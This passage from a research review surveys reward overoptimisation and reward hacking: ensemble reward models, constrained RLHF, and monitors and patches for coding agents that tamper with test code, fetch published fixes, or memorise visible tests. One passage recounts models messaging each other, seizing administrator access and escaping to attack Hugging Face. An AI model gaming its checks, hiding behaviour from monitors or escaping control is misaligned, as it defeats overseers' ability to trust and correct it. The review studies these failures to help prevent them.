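In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave at the start. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

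R(d) = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/2β. They fitted this curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's errors were more damaging than independent bell-curve noise, which would have let the score keep rising, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. OpenAI reported that in its work on summarisation and similar tasks, the turning point for reinforcement learning came at a KL divergence of about 10. Best-of-n sampling would need some 60,000 answers per question to reach that divergence.

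*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated this set-up with five proxies instead of one. All five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the newly added scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Half of the experiments also reversed 25 percent of the gold model's verdicts to imitate disagreement among human raters. The paper compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty of λ times the variance.

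Suppose all five models give a decent answer 1.8, while four give a poor answer 1 and a faulty fifth gives it 6. The poor answer has the higher mean, 2.0, but its minimum is only 1. Penalizing its variance of 4 with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in the experiments, lowers its score from 2.0 to 0. The decent answer therefore scores higher under both cautious rules.

The experimental results were consistent with this. With best-of-n sampling on up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline under either cautious rule, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules outperformed single reward models, by about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward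 model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They worked with human preference data and varied where the reward models came from. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining, and others combined five fine-tunings of one pretrained model. On summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model acted as judge and compared each system's best-of-n output with the original system's:

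| Reward used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90.0% |

More varied ensembles did better. The combination rule mattered less than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. The rule probably mattered more in the earlier experiments because a cautious rule helps most when one member makes a mistake the others avoid, and Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, which may produce many such mistakes.

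### Why reward models share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues also found loopholes that the ensemble did not close. When they trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three members. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists. With a reward for summary quality, summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the original. With a reward for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these shortcuts highly, so a cautious rule for combining the scores had no disagreement to act on.

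How the metrics are combined matters a lot. Suppose each of five reward models overrates one bad answer in ten, and the reward is the minimum of their scores. A bad answer then gets a high reward only if all five models overrate it.

If five reward models each overrate one bad answer in ten and their errors are independent, the probability that all five overrate the same bad answer is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An optimiser that tries 1,000 bad answers has about a 1 percent chance of finding one that all five overrate. Now suppose each model has the same error rate, but half of its errors come from a cause that affects all five, such as the raters' liking for lists. All five then overrate about one bad answer in twenty, so the same search finds around 50. Adding a hundred more reward models with the same weakness would not change that number.

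Averaging has the same limit. If k metrics each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρσ². In the bell-curve example from the previous section, averaging three metrics with independent errors raised the expected true value from 0.8m to 0.92m. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three metrics raises it only to 0.86m, and adding more can't raise it above 0.89m.

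Reward models trained on similar data can make the same errors for several reasons. If the raters slightly preferred longer summaries, every model can learn that preference. Models that share pretraining also start with the same representation of which texts are alike. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with different pretraining ranked different answers first out of 16 candidates more than half the time, yet they still scored length and lists similarly. Optimisation pushes a system towards answers unlike any in the training data, where all the models may wrongly extend the same mild preference.

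A judge can share these errors too. The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they instead used a separate language model that had not seen those data.

Later work has done more to reduce the computing power that ensembles need than to make their members independent. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared model and reports about the same gold score as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save computing power, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models into one, or giving each ensemble member a small trainable add-on. These designs share a base model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that shared pretraining made their ensembles less effective.

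*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the reward wherever an ensemble's estimates diverge or simulated human raters disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simple grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The method assumes that the reward's error is large only where disagreement is large. That assumption fails for the list-writing assistant, because its reward models agreed with each other and were wrong.

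Replacing human raters with AI judges probably doesn't supply the missing independence. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), a system trained on an AI judge's verdicts inherits that judge's blind spots. The survey adds that when systems and evaluators adapt to each other over repeated rounds, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

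The preference data also limit how much true reward can improve, however the metrics are combined. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study a simplified model with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K. They prove that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than about √min(log M, K). The proof lets the optimiser use the comparisons directly, so the limit applies however designers turn them into reward models. Training five models on the same comparisons, for example, can't raise it. In their experiments, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained between 97 and 99 percent of the variation in the results.

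Because of the logarithm, when data are the bottleneck, raising the maximum gain by 41 percent requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Allowing more optimisation than log M supports brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

### Stopping each metric before it misleads

Gao and colleagues found that a proxy can be a good guide up to a point, and a constraint lets designers use it only up to that point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this with two metrics at once in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model against a reward model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One metric compared the wording of its reply with a reference reply, and the other checked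 whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. An average of several other text-quality measures stood in for the true goal.

Optimising either metric alone raised the evaluation score at first and then lowered it. The metric's value at the turning point is called its proxy point. Because the metrics were correlated, the best pair of values for using them together differed from their separate proxy points. Designers who test each metric by itself may therefore set the wrong limits.

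The most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting behaviour while requiring each metric to equal its proxy point. Let V₀ measure closeness to the original model, Vᵢ the average score on metric i, and θᵢ its target. The training method looks for a policy that maximises

V₀ + μ₁(V₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(V₂ − θ₂),

and adjusts the weights μ as it goes. A metric that is below its target gains weight, and one that is above its target loses weight. The weights can become negative, in which case the optimiser earns more by bringing the score back down. In effect, the reward is a weighted sum whose weights keep changing.

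This version had the best evaluation score at the end of training, slightly ahead of one that treated the targets as minimums and let the intent score overshoot. Both beat a weighted sum whose weights Moskovitz and colleagues took from the best of ten trial runs. The constrained method also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10 percent too high or too low made the results worse. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum but capped each metric at its proxy point, was unstable and did less well.

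The final weights may not produce the best policy when used in an ordinary sum. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the assumption that they will the scalarization fallacy. Suppose the summary system can write either 100-word summaries that cover half of the key points or 300-word summaries that cover 90 percent, and its summaries may average at most 200 words. The best policy alternates between the two and covers 70 percent on average. Under a fixed penalty per word, one of the two lengths always scores higher, except at a single penalty where they tie. At that penalty, every mix of the two scores the same, so the sum doesn't favour the right proportion.

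Tessler (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, had already turned constraints into an added penalty, partly because agents exploit loopholes in their rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues added a way to set the thresholds where the metrics stop being useful. To find those points, they had to consult the true measure, using either several complete training runs or repeated evaluations during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a learned reward model and likewise finds the threshold by plotting its scores against a gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the true measure and suggest that designers could pause training occasionally to ask human evaluators. Their own test used two metrics, one small model and automatic measures in place of people.

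### Training against every plausible proxy

The minimum over five reward models protects against errors that at least one of them avoids. A method from 2026 takes the minimum over a much larger set, which includes rewards that nobody has trained. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, such as the system before optimisation, and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across its behaviour. They then consider every reward function with that correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

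maximise over policies π the minimum over rewards R of J(π, R).

Even if all five members of an ensemble overrate lists, this set can contain a reward that doesn't, as long as lists are rare enough in the reference policy's answers for the correlation to hold.

The search over infinitely many rewards reduces to one formula. Let a be the increase in the proxy score, measured in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how far the policy's behaviour has shifted from the reference. The improvement in true reward is then at least

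r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²).

The quantity χ² − a² measures the part of the shift that does not affect the proxy score. The proxy gives no evidence about that part, so the formula treats it as doing as much harm as the correlation allows. Suppose a = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.46 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.4, it could fall by as much as 0.52, so the method would search for a smaller or better-targeted change.

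Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and a language model. They compared it mainly with an earlier method from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which optimises the given proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. The new method did better under the worst-case rewards and was competitive on the true reward. In the language-model test, they also tried an ensemble of the kind studied by Eisenstein and colleagues. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and did worse in the worst case.

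The worst-case results are partly due to the design, since the new method optimises the worst case directly. Caution can also rule out real improvements. *Correlated Proxies* proves, for its own similar guarantee, that a policy can improve both the proxy and the true reward even when no policy has a guaranteed improvement above zero. An optimiser that required a guaranteed improvement would then never leave the reference policy.

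The guarantee also fails when the policy does something the reference policy never does, because the correlation is measured only on the reference policy's behaviour. Some of the trained policies did this, and Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case averages and reported separately how often it happened. They also had no principled way to choose r, and settled on values between 0.3 and 0.9 by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. Designers could instead estimate r before optimisation by asking people to score a sample of the reference policy's outputs.

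## What do AI systems do after a known loophole is patched?

After designers patch a loophole by changing the reward, the optimiser searches again. Sometimes the shortcut disappears and real performance rises, and sometimes the system finds another shortcut. The patch can also have a loophole of its own, as the brevity score did when it rewarded compressed summaries. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision. They are usually rewarded for passing automated tests, and researchers can check the results with other tests that the agents never saw.

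### Patches that removed the shortcut

In December 2025, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, compared several patches for a deliberate flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned another 0.5. The flaw let the model replace the code that checked its answers, so a wrong solution could earn full marks. The prompt did not mention that this was possible.

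Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09 percent of the time. It found the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps in every unpatched run. By the end of training, it exploited the flaw in 79 percent of its answers to test problems. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the checking code.

Most of the patches relied on a monitor that flagged answers as hacking. The penalty took as many points from a flagged answer as a correct solution earns, while screening left flagged answers out of the training update. The researchers tried a perfect monitor, versions of it with some verdicts deliberately reversed, a probe of the model's internal activity, and another language model as a judge. They ran each combination three times.

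With the perfect monitor, the penalty cut hacking to about zero and screening cut it to 0.9 percent. The models trained with each method also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. The researchers could not explain why, but the result shows that closing a loophole does not have to reduce performance.

Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. The probe was right only about 80 percent of the time during training, yet no hacking remained when the researchers used it with the penalty. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 percent of the time, the hacking rate averaged 15 percent because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. The language-model judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still suppressed hacking, but they also punished many honest answers, and the model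 learned less programming.

A 90 percent accurate monitor could fail because of how points were assigned. A hack earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if the monitor missed it, for an average of 0.8. An honest wrong answer earned 0.5, so on problems that the model seldom solved, hacking still scored higher on average than an honest attempt. If a hack gains r points and the monitor catches it with probability p, the penalty must be larger than r/p to make hacking score lower than an honest wrong answer. Here that threshold is 3.33 points instead of 3. A less reliable monitor needs a larger penalty, so an honest answer loses more points when it is wrongly flagged.

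Screening was generally less effective because it withholds the reward for hacking without discouraging it. Even with the perfect monitor, the model kept replacing the checking code in answers that were otherwise correct, and did so more often as training went on. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that it may exploit the flaw and removing that permission afterwards. The model then hacked very little in some runs and almost constantly in others. The prompt that gave the best protection also harmed the model's programming ability the most.

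The experiment used a small model and one planted flaw that the researchers already understood. It shows that a patch can work, but it is weaker evidence of what a system does when it has other shortcuts.

### Shortcuts that replaced the patched ones

Alibaba's Qwen team patched a known loophole when it trained the 80-billion-parameter coding model described in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). In each task, the agent received a real software project with a known bug and earned a reward for a fix that passed the tests. The original programmers had already published their own fix, and traces of it could remain in the project's version history. The team removed those traces before training.

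Later in training, the agent learned to retrieve the published repairs in other ways, including over the internet. The team blocked commands that tried to reach a code repository over the network, and told the agent which action it had prohibited. It could not cut off internet access entirely, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. In the run with this blocker, the average number of turns the agent took on a task rose from 50 to 130, which the team interpreted as a growing ability to carry out long tasks. After inspecting the agent's logs, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated reward hacking.

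The problem returned in later work by the same team. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines another Qwen model in training environments that already had protections against several known shortcuts. It compares how often different behaviours led to passed tests:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
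| Fitting the repair to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Tampering was no longer associated with success, but retrieving a solution was. The team takes this as a sign that its earlier protections had reduced the advantage of the known shortcuts. That is plausible, but agents may also tamper more on tasks they can't solve, which would lower the pass rate of runs with tampering regardless of the protections.

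The team then added a monitor that checked the whole record of an attempt, including its commands, network use and edits, against a list of suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found a match. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of attempts, mainly ones that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Any new shortcut that recurred went on the list for the next stage.

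Averaged over three benchmarks of software repair, the results were:

| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

With the monitor, the total pass rate fell by almost eight percentage points, while unflagged passes rose by twenty. Designers who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training even as unflagged passes dropped sharply.

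How much the model really improved is less certain, because the same monitor was used for both the training penalty and the final evaluation. If the model found a shortcut that was not on the list, it would count as an unflagged pass. Penalising a model for what a monitor flags can also teach it to hide its behaviour, as Rogero warns.

A patch may also come too late. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the access, patched those particular flaws and continued training, but the models had already been rewarded for looking for flaws. Days later they found a new way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they broke out onto the internet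 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Patches with loopholes of their own

A reward signal that OpenAI added for its "Nerdy" personality led its models to mention goblins and gremlins more often. As these mentions increased under the Nerdy personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI did not add the reward to close a loophole, but a metric added for that purpose can go wrong in the same way.

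The habit did not stop immediately when OpenAI removed the signal. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent. Filtering the training data also required some judgement, because mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

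Patching a loophole with an instruction may do little. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an independent evaluator, in which reward hacking occurred in 80 percent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent. Asking the model to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95 percent.

*The Verification Horizon* reports a loophole in a more elaborate reward, used to train a model to build web pages. Automated tests can't tell whether a page looks good, so the Qwen team had language models judge pages against checklists averaging about 26 items, which covered function, content, appearance, layout and other qualities. When the judges supplying the training reward saw only source code and still images, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. The checklist items were varied but shared a weakness, because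 the judge had to infer from the code how the page would behave.

The team replaced this judge with one that scored recordings of the page in use. A planning model chose a series of clicks, scrolls and other actions, and a browser carried them out. The length of the code stayed stable and test scores rose further. The repair worked by letting the judge observe how the page behaved, which a length penalty would not have done.

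A judge's wording can also contain loopholes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that an automatic revision of a system's prompt raised one score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The score measured how well the system's explanations agreed with the judge's expectations. The new prompt had only adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects. As with the search agent's added rewards, a secondary score improved without improvement in the main task.

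More detailed instructions can also make an AI evaluator less accurate. The Qwen team built one for whole software projects and revised its prompt whenever they noticed a recurring mistake. Early versions read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests. Over four versions, the share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best of several projects rose from 57.9 to 67.4 percent. A fifth version added long lists of prohibited commands and more procedures, and the share fell to 59.6 percent. The team thinks the extra rules overwhelmed the model.

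### Do more tests close the gap?

The obvious way to close loopholes in a set of software tests is to write more tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested how well this works by having agents build 30 kinds of program, from a small parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each required feature separately, and the agents could run them as often as they liked. Hidden tests, the held-out measure, checked whether the features worked together, as the specification also required. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

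Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, which represents the more serious cases, the gap between visible and hidden test results grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. However, length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

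Zhao and colleagues then added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database program, rose by 25 points for a compiler (which translates code into a form a computer can run), and barely changed on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to. The compiler agent struggled because the new tests made conflicting demands on closely connected parts of its code. The database result is encouraging but rests on only 11 hidden tests, each worth about nine points.

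An agent that honestly tries to make several features work together, and fails, can produce the same gap as one that cheats. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features could not share information.

Searching for a higher score can discard better work. In one deliberate exploit, an agent produced a supposed compiler that had memorised the expected results of the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests.

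Even a large set of tests can miss a whole type of error. Zhao and colleagues also examined a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject but this one accepted. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

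In an earlier version of the study, included as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to review their own work for reward hacking whenever the visible score improved. This patch cut the rate of hacking from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on 43 tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips, but on ten algorithm design problems the rate rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

Hidden tests don't catch every kind of hacking. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could easily cheat on by storing the expected answers or editing the test files. Hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases. Such a judge can look for visible signs of cheating, but a program whose features fail when combined may contain none.

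### Why no single verifier is enough

*The Verification Horizon* explains these mixed results by comparing what different verifiers, meaning ways of checking an agent's work, can do. A good training reward has to be cheap enough to use on a huge number of attempts. It has to reflect what the user wants, and it has to remain reliable as the model gets better at exploiting it. The Qwen team's assessment of three common verifiers is roughly as follows:

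| Verifier | Cheap at scale | Reflects what users want | Resists exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Yes | Only in part | Fairly well |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Yes | Poorly |
| Human expert | No | Yes | Yes |

The team also tried learning from users' reactions, using more than 125,000 records of its own company's engineers working with a coding assistant. The team considers users the most faithful verifiers, but users rarely say whether they are satisfied. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of their messages were neutral, 20.0 percent were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. The team needed a language model to interpret these messages, so the approach still depended on an automated judge. Training on the results nevertheless raised the success rate on one internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 percent.

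The team concludes that designers need several kinds of verifier and must keep updating them as the model improves. Its experiments support this better than its theoretical argument does. The team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective and cites Skalse and colleagues, but they proved only that the opportunity for reward hacking nearly always exists. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding whether any given program has a particular behavioural property, but doesn't prevent designers from verifying particular programs.

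The verifier's list of suspicious patterns grew as new shortcuts appeared, which suggests that updating the verifier is useful. But the experiments had no comparison monitor with a fixed list, so the benefit of the updates is unknown.

### What do the rates for current models show?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward hacking rates for leading models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

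One current model can have a low rate in scenarios where another hacks more than half the time. Gray Swan's figures don't show whether patching caused the difference, because they don't compare the same model before and after a patch, and the companies' models also differ in training data, rewards and size. The Qwen team's runs with and without a monitor are better evidence on that question, though they cover fewer models.

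A low average can also hide a weakness. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that hacks a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 0.8 percent. The result may also depend on how hard the tasks are. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Rogero highlights its finding that models that do not hack on the standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions.

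Gray Swan says that developers should aim for a hacking rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to hack many times a day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent that hacks 0.8 percent of the time has a 55 percent chance of hacking at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1 percent, the chance is about 98 percent.

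## Why might conflicting metrics work better than metrics that agree?

Designers of coding agents have usually patched a shortcut only after seeing it. Conflicting metrics let them act earlier, by asking what an easy gain on the first metric would use up or damage and measuring that too. The designers of the summary system could do this without foreseeing padding, because they only had to expect that a system rewarded for coverage would use words wastefully.

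Metrics can conflict by definition, because one rewards what the other penalises, as coverage and brevity do with length. They can also conflict because they compete for a limited resource. Suppose the company limits summaries to 150 words and scores them on the findings they report and the qualifications they keep. Neither score penalises what the other rewards, but words used for findings aren't available for qualifications. An agent with an hour to write a program must similarly divide its time between adding features and testing them.

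A conflict over something scarce can fade as models improve, since a better model may write denser sentences and raise both scores within the same 150 words. If the metrics conflict because of how they are defined, the conflict lasts, but it covers only the feature on which they disagree. Choosing better key points raises coverage without adding length.

Metrics can be diverse without conflicting. They are diverse if they respond to different things, and they conflict if what raises one tends to lower the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means their dot product (multiply them feature by feature, then add) is negative. With the features length, selection and truth, coverage has the gradient (1, 1, 0) and brevity has (−1, 0, 0). They conflict because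 their dot product is −1, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees. Coverage and a perfect truth metric, (0, 0, 1), have a dot product of 0, so they are diverse but do not conflict. An AI judge's rating of how thorough a summary seems might have the gradient (1, 2, 0), which is only 18 degrees from coverage, so those two metrics largely agree.

### What does each kind of second metric block?

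Brevity blocks the padding change from the earlier example, (2, −1, 0), but the thoroughness rating doesn't, because the extra length exactly offsets the worse selection. Neither metric blocks the distortion (0, 1, −3), which fits in key points by making false statements.

The table compares options for a second metric to use alongside coverage. A change passes if it lowers neither metric. The percentages are calculated assuming every direction of change is equally likely.

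| Second metric | Effect of padding on it | Effect of distortion on it | Harmful changes that pass | Helpful changes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33% | 67% |
| Thoroughness (agrees) | 0 | +2 | 26% | 64% |
| Brevity (conflicts) | −2 | 0 | 4% | 21% |
| Truth (diverse) | 0 | −3 | 4% | 46% |

Adding a metric that agrees with the existing ones does little to close loopholes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a language model on the combined verdicts of several AI evaluators. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

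The last two rows suggest that metrics may not need to conflict. The truth metric doesn't conflict with coverage, yet it blocks as many harmful changes as brevity does and lets through more than twice as many helpful ones. Perhaps the benefit comes from having diverse metrics. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) argues that designers should keep measures of fairness, privacy and accuracy even when those measures contradict one another, and it considers this objection. Dai and Xiao accept that plurality doesn't logically require conflict, and would prefer metrics that agreed. But they reply that people's values conflict, so almost any set of metrics that represents those values will conflict too, and dropping metrics until the rest agree leaves some people's values out. This is a good reason to tolerate conflict, but it doesn't show that conflict adds protection.

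The designers of the summary system can reply that, in practice, measuring truth means checking every statement against the report, whereas any program can count words. Looking for a conflict helps them find an easily computed metric that falls when the system takes a shortcut. Conflict alone isn't enough, though. A penalty for choosing good key points, (0, −1, 0), also conflicts with coverage, but it would let the padding through and block real improvements.

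### How do paired indicators work?

Grove compares watching an indicator to riding a bicycle, where the rider tends to steer towards whatever he is looking at. He pairs inventory with shortages, so that the shortage measure shows when a manager has cut stocks too far. He also pairs quantity with quality, which usually conflict because they compete for the same working hours.

*Every AI throughput metric needs an instability twin* (2026), a newsletter article on software management, turns Grove's advice into a procedure for teams that use AI coding tools. For each number it reports, a team asks what people would sacrifice if they pursued that number naively. It then measures the sacrifice as often and as carefully as the original number, and reports both to the same audience, so a weekly count of finished work paired with a quarterly satisfaction survey would not qualify. The article describes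 a team whose weekly software releases rose by 40 percent after it introduced a new release tool, while the share of releases it had to undo within a day nearly doubled. The release count alone would not have shown this.

The same article cites the 2025 DORA report, an industry survey which found that organisations with higher AI adoption delivered software faster but less stably. This correlation doesn't prove that AI caused the instability, but it does suggest why teams should pair a measure of speed with one of stability. The article also advises teams to review their pairs of metrics every six months, because new tools can change what people sacrifice.

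These benefits depend on a manager who sees both numbers and can ask what happened, so they may not carry over to training, where the optimiser receives only a combined score.

### Does optimising conflicting metrics make a system more robust?

Dai and Xiao also make the stronger claim that training on conflicting metrics improves the resulting system. They call this effect implicit regularisation, meaning the conflict stops a model from fitting any one score too closely. They propose three mechanisms for it, but the studies they cite offer little evidence that conflicting metrics address reward hacking.

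Poor generalisation and reward hacking are different problems, which is part of the difficulty. A model generalises poorly if it scores well on its training data and badly on new data. Reward hacking can still work on new data. For example, padded summaries would earn high coverage scores even on reports the system had never seen.

First, conflicting gradients keep any one objective from dominating training. Dai and Xiao cite PCGrad and CAGrad, but both methods were designed to reduce conflict. PCGrad (Yu et al.) removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. In the summary example, coverage becomes (0, 1, 0) and brevity becomes (−½, ½, 0), so the system learns to choose better key points and use fewer words. Adding the original gradients also cancels the incentive to pad, and neither approach protects truth.

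Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients aren't harmful on their own, but they hinder learning when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the slope changes sharply from one step to the next. In a test with ten robot tasks, a model trained with PCGrad learned all ten, while an ordinary single model learned fewer than half. CAGrad, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, stays close to the average gradient but takes the step that most improves whichever task improves least. Both papers study the difficulty of learning several tasks together when every task is a real goal. Neither studies a system that raises its scores without doing the tasks.

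Dai and Xiao also credit PCGrad with improving the labelling of indoor scenes by 2.3 percentage points and depth estimates by 0.04 metres. Yu and colleagues report different figures in their main comparison, which included a third task. The labelling score rose from 17.67 to 20.17, and the depth error fell only slightly, from 0.5927 to 0.5904.

The second mechanism relies on having many good models to choose from. When metrics conflict, the best models usually form a Pareto front, the set of options where improving one metric means worsening another. Dai and Xiao argue that designers can choose among the models close to this front, for example to get one that is fairer or easier to interpret, with almost no loss of accuracy. (Their formula for the set mistakenly includes every model, because it only requires a model to be nearly as good as some model, which could be itself.) The metrics don't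 have to conflict for this to work, since many models may also be nearly tied on a single metric. Designers also need some further standard to choose by. With one, they can pick the best of several nearly tied summary systems, but an optimiser left to itself takes whichever scores slightly higher.

The third mechanism is the most relevant to reward loopholes. Dai and Xiao argue that a model that must satisfy two conflicting metrics has to give up shortcuts that serve only one of them. Padding is one such shortcut. But neither of the studies they cite for this contains the result they describe.

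Dai and Xiao write that training medical-image models with differential privacy, which adds noise so that a model can't memorise individual patients, lowered accuracy by 2 percent on internal tests but raised it by 5 percent at an outside hospital. *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* (Ziller, Usynin and colleagues, 2021) reports no test at an outside hospital. On chest X-rays, private training lowered the model's score from 0.960 to 0.848, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Looser privacy settings raised it only to 0.882. At outlining the liver in scans, the private model did almost as well as the ordinary one.

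The other study, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), shows how to adjust a finished predictor's decisions so that its error rates match across groups. Its case study is about credit scores. The method doesn't change how the model is trained, so it can't stop the model from learning a shortcut. Dai and Xiao cite the study for a different result, that a text classifier worked better on new kinds of text after training for both accuracy and independence from gender.

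Conflicting metrics can still block padding as a shortcut, and the arithmetic directly supports this. The claim that they improve robustness in general needs other evidence.

### What if one metric is much easier to satisfy?

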